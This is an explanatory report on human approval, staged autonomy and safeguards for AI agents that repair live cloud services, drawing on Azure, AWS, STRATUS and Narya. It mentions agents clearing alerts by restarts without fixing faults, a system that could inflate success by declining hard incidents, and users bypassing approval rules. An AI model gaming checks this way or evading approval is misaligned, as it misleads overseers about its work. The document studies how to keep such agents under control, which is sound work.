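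Customers can set approval rules for individual tools, and Microsoft's *Tool access policies* gives the order in which those rules apply. A "deny" rule blocks a tool. An "allow" rule runs it immediately, even in review mode. An "ask" rule requires approval in review mode, but in autonomous mode the system approves the request automatically. A customer who writes an "ask" rule for deployments and later switches to autonomous mode will therefore no longer be asked. To require a person's approval in both modes, the customer needs a hook, a custom check that runs before the tool and takes priority over the other rules.

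Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which Microsoft suggests for tools the user has already validated. Standard users can't approve actions, but they could apparently use an "allow" rule to remove the need for approval. Only an administrator's "deny" rule or a hook would stop them.

Microsoft's public statements about approval seem to conflict because they describe different things.

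| Statement | What it describes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any action on the user's behalf requires approval | The preview version, whose guide told users to select review mode but also offered an autonomous one | 2025 |
| The agent acts immediately and reports afterwards | Customers' response plans and scheduled tasks in autonomous mode | 2026 |
| Every change requires human approval | What Microsoft's engineers call "our current production boundary" | 2026 |

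The third statement comes from an engineering post that Microsoft promoted alongside its Ignite conference announcements in November 2026. It most likely describes how Microsoft's engineers run the agent on production systems, while the product lets customers choose a looser rule. It can't be true of every customer, because the same announcements refer to run modes as a current feature.

Even for Microsoft's own systems, it isn't entirely clear when the agent asks a person before acting. The post also describes an unfinished system that classifies actions by risk, and mentions that the agent already takes low-risk actions after an alert without a person present. Another Microsoft post reported that for many internal teams the agent could "autonomously investigate and mitigate" about half of incidents. Microsoft may have been describing an earlier rule, or counting repairs that a person approved.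 A customer should therefore rely on the settings of its own response plans and tool rules rather than on any general statement that the agent asks first.

### Why reviewers approve bad repairs

A perfectly built gate can still pass a harmful repair if the operator approves it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an operator to approve a wrong repair or to overlook a fault because the agent didn't report it. In approval fatigue, a related problem, people who receive many similar requests begin to approve them by habit.

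A better agent can make automation bias worse. In their 2000 paper on levels of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned that people may stop monitoring a system that is highly but not perfectly reliable, and so miss its occasional failures. Suppose an agent makes five proposals a week, 2% of them harmful, and eight engineers take weekly turns on call. The team receives a harmful proposal about once every ten weeks, but each engineer sees one only about once every 80 weeks, after approving dozens of good repairs in a row.

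Fatigue depends more on how the gate divides the work. Five requests a week wouldn't tire anyone, but Microsoft's engineers point out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. Most only read data and need no approval. Even so, three of the four steps in the careful plan for web-4 change something, so applying the plan to all six instances in turn would generate 18 almost identical approval requests. Approving the whole plan would take one click, but nobody would then reconsider the later steps after seeing what the earlier ones did.

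Running a plan in stages is a compromise. AWS introduced its version only days ago and has published no figures on whether operators review stages more carefully than single steps. The gate can also recheck each step's preconditions itself and return to the operator only if one fails, which keeps the number of requests low when everything goes as expected.

Approval is also harder at night, because an engineer who has just woken up has to understand the incident before judging the repair, while the outage continues and pressing "Approve" could end it. The agent's summary is the quickest way to understand the incident, but it is also the argument for the repair. A second approver helps only if that person examines the evidence independently. Someone who reads the same summary and knows that a colleague has already agreed may repeat the colleague's mistake.

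No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often operators approve a remediation agent's repairs on a live service, or how many harmful ones they miss. Narasimha names approval fatigue as a remaining risk of the Kubernetes design but reports no measurements. The product documentation from AWS and Microsoft explains how approval works but gives no approval rates. The earlier model's values of *q*, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer catches, are therefore still assumptions.

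An approval rate alone wouldn't fill this gap. Suppose 10 of 200 proposals are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves 95%. A reviewer who rejects 10 proposals at random also approves 95%, but catches an average of only 0.5 harmful proposals. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a 100% approval rate, but so does a perfect reviewer in a month when the agent proposes nothing harmful.

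A team could measure its reviewers directly by occasionally sending them a proposal it knows is wrong, based on a recorded incident. The gate would have to mark these tests so that the executor could never run them, and the team should avoid sending them during a real outage. At one test a week, 20 tests would take almost five months. If reviewers caught 10 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would still run from about 27% to 73%.

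### Asking only about risky actions

The most common proposal for reducing fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer actions. Narasimha sorts tools by what they do and which environment they act on. Reading is automatic everywhere. Changing something is automatic in development, triggers a notification in staging and requires approval in production. Deleting requires approval in development and staging and isn't allowed in production. Fixed rules like these are easy to understand and test, but they treat a production restart the same way whether it is well supported or a guess.

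Microsoft's engineers are building a system in which a guard outside the agent scores the risk of each proposed action, based on the evidence as well as the operation and its target. A restart scores lower than a shutdown, and an action on a disposable test machine scores lower than one on a machine that other services depend on. The guard also checks whether the evidence is recent and whether several sources support it. Low-risk actions proceed, and the rest wait for a person. The engineers describe this as the least settled part of their design and haven't published any error rates for it.

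Microsoft's existing "allow" rules check much less than this. They match the name of a tool and sometimes its arguments, so they can distinguish a restart from a deletion, but not a restart that follows five completed checks from one that follows three. A user who adds such a rule after one good restart also approves the next one, whatever the reason for it.

Whether selective approval makes repairs safer depends on how well the filter works. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals are harmful, and a reviewer who reads all 100 catches half of the harmful ones. On average, 2.5 harmful repairs get through. Now suppose a filter sends only 20 proposals to the reviewer, including 4 of the harmful ones, and lets the other 80 start without delay. The reviewer has more time for each proposal and catches 80% of the harmful ones. One harmful repair then runs without review and an average of 0.8 get past the reviewer,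 for a total of 1.8.

If the filter recognises only 2 of the 5 harmful proposals, however, 3.4 get through, which is worse than reviewing everything. In general, let *f* be the share of harmful proposals that the filter sends to a person, *q*₁ the share that the reviewer catches when reading everything and *q*₂ the share when reading only the selected ones. Selective approval lets fewer harmful repairs through if

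*f* · *q*₂ > *q*₁.

With these figures, the filter has to recognise more than 62.5% of harmful proposals. That may be difficult, because a filter that reads the same telemetry as the planner can be misled by the same gap. The formula also counts all harmful repairs equally, although a filter that misses only small mistakes would be more useful than one that misses a few disasters.

Dai and colleagues ran the closest published test, in which their risk-based method sent people fewer requests and produced fewer false repairs. But the test used injected faults, so it can't show whether engineers on a live service stay attentive for months when they receive fewer requests.

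Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a score. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends that a person always authorise changes to access roles, new network security rules and exceptions to company policy. Azure SRE Agent doesn't enforce this by itself. Microsoft's list of commands that the agent can run includes creating a role assignment, which needs approval only in review mode. A customer who uses autonomous mode therefore has to add a rule or withhold the permission.

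Approval offers no protection if the operator doesn't read the request. For the worst cases, AWS and Microsoft have removed the operator's choice. AWS's agent won't delete a resource even with approval, and Microsoft blocks its agent's delete commands and sends users to the Azure portal instead. These bans work whether or not anyone is paying attention, but they cover only operations that the company could identify in advance. A ban on deletions wouldn't stop the agent from shutting down the wrong virtual machine.

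## When may the agent act automatically, and what sends it back?

In automatic mode, nobody reads a proposal before the executor carries it out. Limits that operators set in advance have to stop the mistakes a reviewer might have caught. These limits work much better for some repairs than for others, so operators switch on automatic mode for one action class at a time.

### Why restarts and deletions need different rules

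The same agent might propose restarting a stateless instance, which keeps no data that anyone will need after it stops, or deleting a database.

| | Restarting one stateless instance | Deleting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Perhaps once a week, so evidence builds up | Perhaps never in a normal year |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo it, but a fresh copy takes over within a minute | Only a backup can restore the data, and it may be old or missing |
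| Blast radius | One instance out of six | Every service that uses the data |
| Verification | Memory use and error rates show the result in about ten minutes | A missing record may come to light weeks later |

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. They expect agents with more authority to hold many narrow permissions rather than a single broad one.

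The permissions have to be narrow because repairs with similar names can destroy different things. Microsoft's *Automatic instance repairs for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets* describes a feature that repairs unhealthy virtual machines in a group. Its "Restart" option keeps a machine's disks and network address. "Reimage" replaces the operating-system disk but keeps the data disk. "Replace", the default, deletes the machine and its disks and creates a new one. A team that tested only restarts and then allowed "instance repair" would also be allowing the agent to delete disks.

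The right rule can also depend on how bad the outage is. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute global YouTube outage in 2016. Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the problem. They concluded that a repair's risk should match the outage's severity, and that people may knowingly bypass normal procedures when everything is broken. An agent should not get the same exception, because it would then have the most freedom in the rare incidents for which the team has the least evidence.

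These limits apply however capable the agent is. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by engineers at ExxonMobil, rates what a system can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. The system's capability level sets the highest permission level that reviewers can consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If even the lowest level is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

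ExxonMobil gave its supervised data-repair agent level 3 permission, although the agent has level 4 capability. Another ExxonMobil system helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. This system could carry out tasks by itself, but it may only give advice because its conclusions are hard to check and a wrongly sized part can't be exchanged once it is down a well.

A simple system can also have more freedom than a capable one if its scope is small enough. Azure's automatic repair feature fixes faulty machines without diagnosing the fault or waiting for approval. In its basic configuration, it treats any status code other than "OK" from a machine as a fault. Such automatic repair is reasonable only because of the limits on the feature.

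### Safeguards for an automatic repair

An automatic repair should pass through seven safeguards. Most belong in the gate and the executor, so that they still work when the planner is wrong.

**Preconditions** are facts that must be true immediately before the action, and the gate rechecks them just as it does for an approved repair. If the gate can't confirm a precondition, it should treat that precondition as false.

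**A blast-radius check** estimates what happens if the action goes wrong. Malik's system identifies the services and customers that would be affected, checks that enough spare capacity would remain, and looks for other work in progress that could add to the damage. If the estimated impact exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. For example, if web-4 stops, each of the other five instances gets 20% more requests. They can handle this if they are at 50% of capacity, but would be overloaded if they were already at 90%.

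**Rate and concurrency limits** slow down a mistake that the first two checks missed. Azure repairs at most 5% of a group's machines at once, or one at a time if the group has fewer than 20. After a change to a machine, Azure waits 10 to 90 minutes before repairing it. If a faulty health check made every machine look broken, the 5% limit would prevent Azure from deleting them all at once, but Azure would still work through them batch by batch. Azure therefore also suspends repairs if the replacement machines repeatedly turn out unhealthy.

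**Applying a change to a small part of the service first** limits how many users a bad change can reach. Engineers were "pretty sure" that a change to YouTube's caching settings was safe, but it crippled the service for 13 minutes. Walcer and colleagues, who describe the incident, believe a gradual rollout would have contained the damage. Restarting web-4 already affects only one instance, but an agent planning to change a setting on all six should change one and wait before changing the rest.

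Postconditions show whether the repair worked, provided they measure what users experience. In one test in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a program started normally but ran the wrong file. Every instance looked healthy to the platform, yet 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. A cleared alert is also weak evidence of a repair. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, a benchmark for IT agents, repeatedly restarting programs cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

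**Rollback** restores the earlier state if a postcondition fails. Malik's system saves a network device's configuration before changing it, monitors the device for a set period afterwards, and automatically restores the saved version if problems appear. A rollback is another change to a service already in trouble, so the team should test it before an emergency.

**A stop switch** blocks all execution at once. Google's engineers call this a "big red button". They once narrowly avoided a major outage because the person who had submitted a change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread. For a remediation agent, the safest switch withdraws the executor's credentials, because that works even if the gate is faulty. The switch also has to work during an outage. In 2017, Google's teams planned to use the company's own chat and video services to coordinate their response to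 an incident, but it had logged out 350 million users.

A switch can leave a plan half finished, for example with web-4 removed from the load balancer but not yet restarted. The executor should therefore log each completed step for the operator.

### A restart that fails its check

Suppose the restart of web-4 is in automatic mode when the planner proposes it at 14:05.

| Time | Safeguard or step | Result |
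|---|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | Preconditions | Run 9f3c still exists, the other five instances are healthy, and the data is 20 seconds old |
| 14:05:01 | Blast radius | The other five have room for 20% more requests |
| 14:05:01 | Limits | No other repair is running, and this is web-4's first restart today |
| 14:05:02 | Execution | Open requests get 30 seconds to finish, then web-4 restarts |
| 14:06 | Postcondition, start of the ten-minute watch | Memory use is 57% and errors are below 0.1% |
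| 14:12 | Postcondition, sixth minute | Memory use reaches 71%, above the limit of 70% |
| 14:12 | Rollback | None exists, so the executor changes nothing else and pages the operator |

Memory use rose by 14 percentage points in the six minutes after the restart, so the operator has about 12 minutes before web-4 runs out of memory again. Before the restart, memory use had risen by only 12 points in 24 minutes. The faster rise makes a slow leak less likely and supports the other explanation in the agent's record, that web-4 is receiving unusually large requests.

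Without a limit on restarts, the agent could repeat this every few minutes, clearing the alert but losing some customers' requests each time. In a book chapter on its automation, Google describes an early system that paired each test of a new cluster (a large group of servers) with a script to fix the problem. The scripts were supposed to be safe to run every 15 minutes, and the system stopped and notified someone if a fix failed several times. Google later judged the approach deeply flawed. Some tests gave inconsistent results and some fixes weren't safe to repeat, so a false alarm could trigger a fix that left the cluster in an inconsistent state.

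### How STRATUS undoes a repair

Chen and colleagues tried to guarantee rollback. Their system, STRATUS, uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The repair agent works in transactions, sequences of up to 20 commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole.

STRATUS decides which to do by scoring how bad the service's state is before and after:

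μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about quality), and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive, and a total outage scores infinity. If the score after the transaction is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them and may try another plan.

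To make this possible, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. For each command, it adds the affected resource and that resource's earlier state. If the repair agent deletes an instance and then edits a setting twice, the undo agent reverses the second edit, then the first, and then the deletion. On Kubernetes, the undo agent can often reverse a change by submitting the resource's earlier description, and Kubernetes then recreates the resource.

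In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program. The score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS reverses the repair and the score returns to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change.

As a result, the score never exceeds its initial value *b* when no transaction is in progress, a guarantee Chen and colleagues call Transactional No-Regression. In their proof, the score starts at *b*, and read-only agents don't change it. A transaction that STRATUS keeps can't raise the score, and one that it undoes returns the service to its earlier state.

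The guarantee depends on assumptions about writing and undoing, and the paper adds a limit on length:

- Only one agent changes the service at a time.
- Undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly.
- No transaction has more than a fixed number of commands, which limits how long it can run.

STRATUS enforces the first with a lock. For the second, it rejects any action it can't undo and replaces some destructive actions with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also does not allow deleting a namespace, a named group of resources in Kubernetes.

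The proof follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a repair never makes things worse. Customers still experience what happens during a transaction, including the rise from 15 to 30. The proof also assumes the service doesn't change while agents are only reading, but a real fault can get worse by itself. The score covers only what monitoring detects, so it wouldn't reflect a deleted backup. The lock controls only STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer or another program could change the same resource, and an undo could then overwrite their work. According to the paper, perfect undo remains difficult where a program has its own data or interacts with outside systems.

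### What the benchmarks show about undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also removed its ability to undo and then its ability to retry.

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
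| Best earlier agent in the comparison | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. STRATUS solved eight of the ITBench problems because restarting the affected programs removed the injected fault. On a real service, a wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there after a restart.

The retries also took time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per repair problem on AIOpsLab, compared with less than 4 minutes for the best earlier agent. It retried at least once in more than 80% of those problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt could affect customers until STRATUS reversed it.

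A newer test makes undo look less important for success. Clark and colleagues tested agents on 90 scenarios using Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5%, the best result of any agent, which they credited to its undo-and-retry design. But Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. The best reason to require undo is therefore to limit damage, not to raise the success rate. Limiting damage is also the benefit that matters most for automatic mode, but neither paper measured it, because both scored only whether the failure ended and not how much harm the failed attempts did.

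### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects remain even after a perfect rollback of the configuration:

- An agent can't take back an email, a payment or a password that it has revealed.
- Deleted data is gone if there is no usable backup.
- An older release may be unable to read data that the newer one has already saved in a different format.
- A restart drops any requests that don't finish in time and erases the program's memory. For web-4, that memory held the evidence missing from the diagnosis.

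A similar effect occurred at Google in 2017, when a failure in the login system caused 32,000 home routers and Wi-Fi devices to reset to factory settings. Repairing the login system couldn't restore the settings their owners had chosen.

A team can make some of these actions reversible by adding a delay. For example, the executor could disconnect a database and keep it for 30 days before anyone deletes it. If that isn't possible, the team has to consider what the action would destroy. A deletion without a backup is unsuitable for automatic mode. The restart of web-4 is also irreversible, but it can still be suitable because it destroys little of value and a working copy soon takes over.

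### Malik's trust levels

Malik's system for Azure's network has five levels of trust, which correspond only roughly to the three modes.

| Level | What happens | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | The agent suggests an action and a person carries it out | None, since in shadow mode the operator doesn't see the suggestion |
| 1, supervised | The agent acts after a person approves | Acknowledgement |
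| 2, monitored | The agent acts and a person reviews the action afterwards | Automatic |
| 3, autonomous | The agent handles approved categories without a person | Automatic |
| 4, self-improving | The agent can also refine its own procedures | Automatic, but with an agent that keeps changing |

Level 2 is a useful addition to the three modes. The agent makes the repair without waiting for anyone, but a person still checks every result, so the team learns about mistakes that the postconditions missed.

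To move up a level, the agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help, the average time to resolution, the share of its actions that were wrong or unnecessary, how often the system rolls back its changes, and how often people override it. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds.

Some of these measures don't work at every level, so a team needs a different set for each promotion. An agent that only gives advice has no rollbacks, and an agent that needs approval can't resolve anything without help. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, and a rising number of rollbacks could mean either worse repairs or better checks.

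Demotion relies on circuit breakers, rules that withdraw authority automatically when failures pass a limit. If the agent fails too often in one category of incident, it drops to a lower level of authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Frequent overrides trigger a review, which may also lead to demotion.

### An example rule for one action class

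*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends a written contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract lists the permitted tools, required evidence and checks, execution limits, rollout and rollback duties, and records to keep. The table gives example promotion and demotion terms, with illustrative numbers, for restarting one stateless instance.

| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
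| Shadow to acknowledgement | 10 proposals for separate faults, with at least 8 judged correct and none harmful; the executor also completes 20 restarts in a sandbox |
| Acknowledgement to automatic | 20 approved restarts for separate faults, with at least 17 meeting the postcondition and none harmful; an engineer signs the promotion |
| Automatic to acknowledgement | 1 harmful restart, or 3 failed postconditions in the last 10 restarts |
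| Every automatic class to acknowledgement | 2 harmful actions of any kind within 7 days |
| Any mode to shadow | A new model, tool or monitoring source, or a major change to the agent's instructions |

Even after twenty restarts without harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 14%. At that rate, with the 15 minutes assumed earlier for a harmful restart, the expected harm would be about 2 minutes per restart, well below the 12-minute wait for approval.

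Requiring 17 successes distinguishes good agents from mediocre ones fairly well. An agent whose restarts work 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, while one whose restarts work 70% of the time has an 11% chance.

The circuit breaker's limit involves a similar compromise. If three failures in ten restarts trip it, an agent that normally fails 10% of the time has a 7% chance of losing its authority in a given set of ten. If its failure rate rises to 40%, that chance is 83%. A limit of two failures would demote the worse agent 95% of the time, but also the good one 26% of the time.

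The main weakness of this rule is that it is slow. If the service needs ten such restarts every 12 weeks, promotion from shadow to automatic mode takes at least 36 weeks. An agent that suddenly started failing every time would take almost four weeks to reach three failures. Because of this delay, a single harmful restart is enough for demotion, and the limits within each incident are especially important.

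The rule makes demotion easier than promotion because an unjustified promotion can extend an outage, while an unnecessary demotion adds some waiting. If only its results have worsened, a demoted agent goes to acknowledgement mode rather than shadow mode, because the results of approved repairs still provide evidence of what works. A demotion takes effect with the agent's next proposal.

### Why a changed agent returns to shadow mode

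Zhao and colleagues treat promotion as a reversible decision, which a team should withdraw when the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use change materially. In their formula for the agent's next step, a new model changes the policy π, a new tool changes *T*, and a new monitoring source changes *O*. After any of these changes, the old record describes a different agent, or the same agent with different information.

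Changing the model can have a large effect. STRATUS solved 69.2% of AIOpsLab's repair problems with GPT-4o, but only 23.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. In Clark and colleagues' test, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5 cut the success rate from 78.5% to 40.4%. A stronger model would probably do better overall, but it might still fail at a repair that the old one handled well.

An agent's tools also affect how reliably it works. In a small pilot, Bracciale and colleagues found that agents generally completed a routine network task more reliably with higher-level tools, which handle more of the details. A new tool can also give the agent a new way to change the service. A new monitoring source only adds information, but an agent may mistake an unfamiliar signal for a fault. All the agents that Clark and colleagues tested tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even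 when it was unrelated to the failure.

The service can change while the agent stays the same. Google found that its scripts for setting up clusters became less accurate as engineers made more than a thousand changes a day to the systems involved. The decline did not affect the speed of the work right away, so a team watching only speed would have noticed it late.

A team cannot return to shadow mode a thousand times a day, and a team that changes its model every three months would never complete a 36-week trial if each change restarted it. Teams can shorten the process by replaying past incidents after every update and starting a new shadow period only after major changes. If only the planner has changed, much of the earlier evidence about the executor, the limits and the postconditions remains valid. The old version can also stay in automatic mode while the new one runs in shadow mode.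 The new version's later proposals in an incident are then less informative, because the old version may already have repaired the fault.

Zhao and colleagues list six questions for a team to answer before it gives an agent more authority. The answers below are for restarting web-4.

| Question | Answer for web-4 |
|---|---|
| Which components and periods support each claim? | web-4 and the five other instances, from 13:41 to 14:05 |
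| Which tools can the agent call? | Searches of metrics, logs, traces and recent changes, and a request to the gate |
| Which calls change the service? | Only the restart, through the executor |
| How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to act? | It gives a confidence value and an alternative cause, or abstains |
| What confirms recovery, and what triggers rollback? | Memory below 70% and errors below 0.1% for ten minutes; with no rollback available, a failure pages the operator |
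| Which level of testing supports the requested authority? | Twenty approved restarts on the live service |

The survey recommends making the answers machine-readable where possible, because permissions, tools and service ownership change more often than the agent's instructions. A program could then compare the answers with the current settings every day. If the program found a second tool that can change the service, it could return the agent to shadow mode before the agent used that tool.

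## How well has staged deployment worked in production?

Several organisations report good results from software that repairs live services, but none of the accounts described here compares a staged deployment with an unstaged one. The best-controlled experiment tested how software should choose between repairs, and the account closest to a staged deployment has no control group.

### An audit of 22 systems

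Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and two changed a service within fixed limits. None carried out repairs that an operator had approved, so these evaluations don't test acknowledgement mode.

The survey also grades the evidence for each system.

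| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | Benchmarks, including injected faults | How accurate the system is compared with others |
| E2 | Replay of real past incidents | The same for a realistic mix of incidents, but with hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, a shadow period or a deployed tool | That people use the system |
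| E4 | A live trial or comparison that measures recovery and harm | Whether outcomes improved |

A grade covers only the part of a system that researchers tested. If a company uses a tool's data collector every day but has tested the tool's diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnosis results still count as offline evidence.

Twelve of the 22 systems reach E3, but 11 of those only advise or investigate. The exception, Nissist, works from written troubleshooting guides, carries out the repairs its software supports, and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, the other system that acts, only on benchmarks, and neither system has E4 evidence.

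Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence about agents with more authority to act, because testing an action exposes the live service to the mistakes the test is meant to measure. By contrast, researchers at Microsoft could safely test a diagnostic model on more than 40,000 past incidents.

The audit's search ended in August 2026 and left out the Azure Networking system and the Elasticsearch agent described below, both of which make changes without approval. Including them would raise the number of systems that act from two to four, but it would not add to the controlled evidence.

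### Narya's experiments on live servers

Zhao and colleagues found only one system with E4 evidence in the wider literature, and it doesn't use a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Narya, which predicts which of Microsoft Azure's physical servers will soon fail and acts before the failures interrupt customers' virtual machines. Azure had run Narya for 15 months by the time of the paper.

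Narya can't invent a repair. For each type of predicted failure, it chooses from a few prepared options.

| Option | What happens to the suspect server |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | It carries on as before |
| Avoid, then reset | Azure places new virtual machines elsewhere if it can, then returns the server to normal use |
| Block, migrate, reset | Azure places no new machines there, moves running ones away if it can, then returns the server to normal use |
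| Block, migrate, inspect | The same, except that the server goes for diagnosis and any remaining machines restart elsewhere |
| Block, soft reboot | Azure reloads the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines |

Azure had previously used the fourth option for every predicted failure. Levy and colleagues argue that engineers can't work out the best option in advance, because hardware, software and customers' workloads vary too much and keep changing. Narya therefore compares the options by experiment. In its basic design, it assigns each suspect server to one of the options at random, with equal probability, and counts the interruptions that follow.

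Three details keep the comparison fair. A server that Narya flags twice for the same problem gets the same option both times, since its two results would be related. The count starts when Narya selects an option rather than when the action begins, so it includes interruptions that happen while a slow option is pending. It also includes interruptions on the servers that receive the migrated machines. When one option causes significantly fewer interruptions than the others, Azure adopts it for all servers with the same problem and keeps monitoring the results.

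The measure is the annual interruption rate:

AIR = (interruptions in a period / total days that virtual machines ran in that period) × 365 × 100

An AIR of 5 means that 100 virtual machines running for a year would have five interruptions in total. Azure counts interruptions rather than minutes of downtime because even a short interruption can force a database through a long recovery. The results therefore don't show whether outages became shorter.

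In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26.2% compared with the old fixed strategy. Choosing the best available option every time would have reduced them by 35.4%, so Narya achieved about three quarters of the possible gain. Over the first eight months of 2020, the monthly reduction was mostly between 20% and 40%. These percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware faults that Narya targets, and Microsoft keeps the underlying rates confidential.

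The long-run figures are less certain than those from a single experiment because once Azure stops using an old strategy, it has to estimate what that strategy would have done. In the summer of 2020, a firmware update made one prediction rule flag many healthy servers. Narya's estimated advantage jumped because the old strategy would have handled these servers badly. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure because engineers would probably have fixed the old strategy too.

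Some experiments contradicted what the engineers expected. The soft reboot had done well in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 live servers where Narya tried it after disk-controller errors, because the servers didn't meet its preconditions. A shadow log would have contained 51 reasonable-looking proposals unless the gate also checked those preconditions. For another fault, doing nothing at first looked slightly better than blocking the server and migrating its virtual machines, but from late March 2020 blocking and migrating was consistently better, for reasons the engineers never found.

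To follow such changes, Narya can use a bandit, a method that gives more servers to whichever option is doing best while still trying the others. Azure typically reserved 5% or 10% of decisions for trying other options. Narya also logs the probability of each choice, which operators' logs lack. Using Narya's logs, Levy and colleagues estimated that in February and March 2020, bandits would have caused 14.4% fewer interruptions than the fixed random assignment.

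Narya's advantage came from better choices and new options. For one storage fault, returning the server to use instead of sending it for diagnosis cut interruptions by about half. Staging can't explain the advantage, because both strategies in the comparison acted automatically. For disk-controller errors, the engineers went straight from offline analysis to random assignment on live servers. This experiment was acceptable because its options were narrowly limited, and even the worst was something Azure already knew how to do. Narya is good evidence for testing a small set of known actions on live systems, and it suggests that a shadow period isn't always necessary first.

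Azure later combined Narya's approach with fault detection and repair in a larger system that began operating in 2024. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits the system with a further reduction in reboots of more than 36%. Because the system combined several changes, this figure doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Azure Networking's 18 months

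The most detailed account of a gradual move to automatic repair comes from another part of Azure. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how Azure Networking introduced an agent over 18 months on a network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day.

| Phase | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3 months | Engineers standardised the existing automatic responses |
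| Recommendations | 4 months | The agent recommended repairs and people decided |
| Transition | 5 months | The agent gradually gained authority to act |
| Expansion | 6 months | Automatic repair grew from 12 categories of incident to 47 |

During the recommendation phase, 94% of the agent's recommendations were accurate. By the end, the agent resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without a person, in an average of 5 minutes, compared with an average of 10.2 hours for common incidents at the start. Malik reports that no automatic action caused an incident in the two most severe categories, and that on-call engineers regained 40% of their time. In the companion paper on the system's design, Malik adds that the agent made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers.

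Engineers saw the agent's recommendations in the second phase, so this wasn't a shadow-first deployment. Neither paper explains how the team judged accuracy. If Malik counted a recommendation as accurate whenever the engineer followed it, the 94% figure would overstate how often the agent was independently right.

The 96.6% depends on which incidents qualified. In Malik's design, an intake agent decides whether the system can handle each incident. If "qualified" means the incidents that passed this check, the system could raise its success rate by declining the difficult ones. Malik doesn't report how many qualified. The table shows what the published percentages would mean for three invented shares of qualifying incidents, assuming 3,000 incidents a day and one repair per resolved incident.

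| Share that qualifies | Resolved without people each day | Share of all incidents | Unnecessary repairs each day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 1,449 | 48% | 72 |
| 90% | 2,608 | 87% | 130 |

In the first row, the agent would be useful for a small group of familiar faults, while in the last it would run most of the network's incident response.

The repair times also describe different groups of incidents. The 10.2-hour figure covers common incidents before the change, while the 5-minute figure covers only those that the agent resolved by itself. If people still took 10.2 hours to resolve the other 3.4% of qualified incidents, the average for all qualified incidents would be about 26 minutes (0.966 × 5 + 0.034 × 612), five times the published figure but still far below 10.2 hours. A larger uncertainty is how long the qualified incidents took before the change.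 Malik recommends starting with frequent, simple incidents, which people may already have resolved faster than average.

The record of no severe incidents could be strong evidence, but Malik didn't publish the number of repairs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of severe harm. At 290 repairs a day for six months, the agent would have made about 52,000. If those repairs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 0.006% per repair.

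Without a control group, it is impossible to say what caused the improvement. During the same 18 months, engineers standardised their rules and spent three months restructuring the network's monitoring data. Incidents may also have spent part of the original 10.2 hours waiting for an engineer, a delay that a simple script could have eliminated. Giving a few regions the new data and rules but no agent would have shown how much the agent added.

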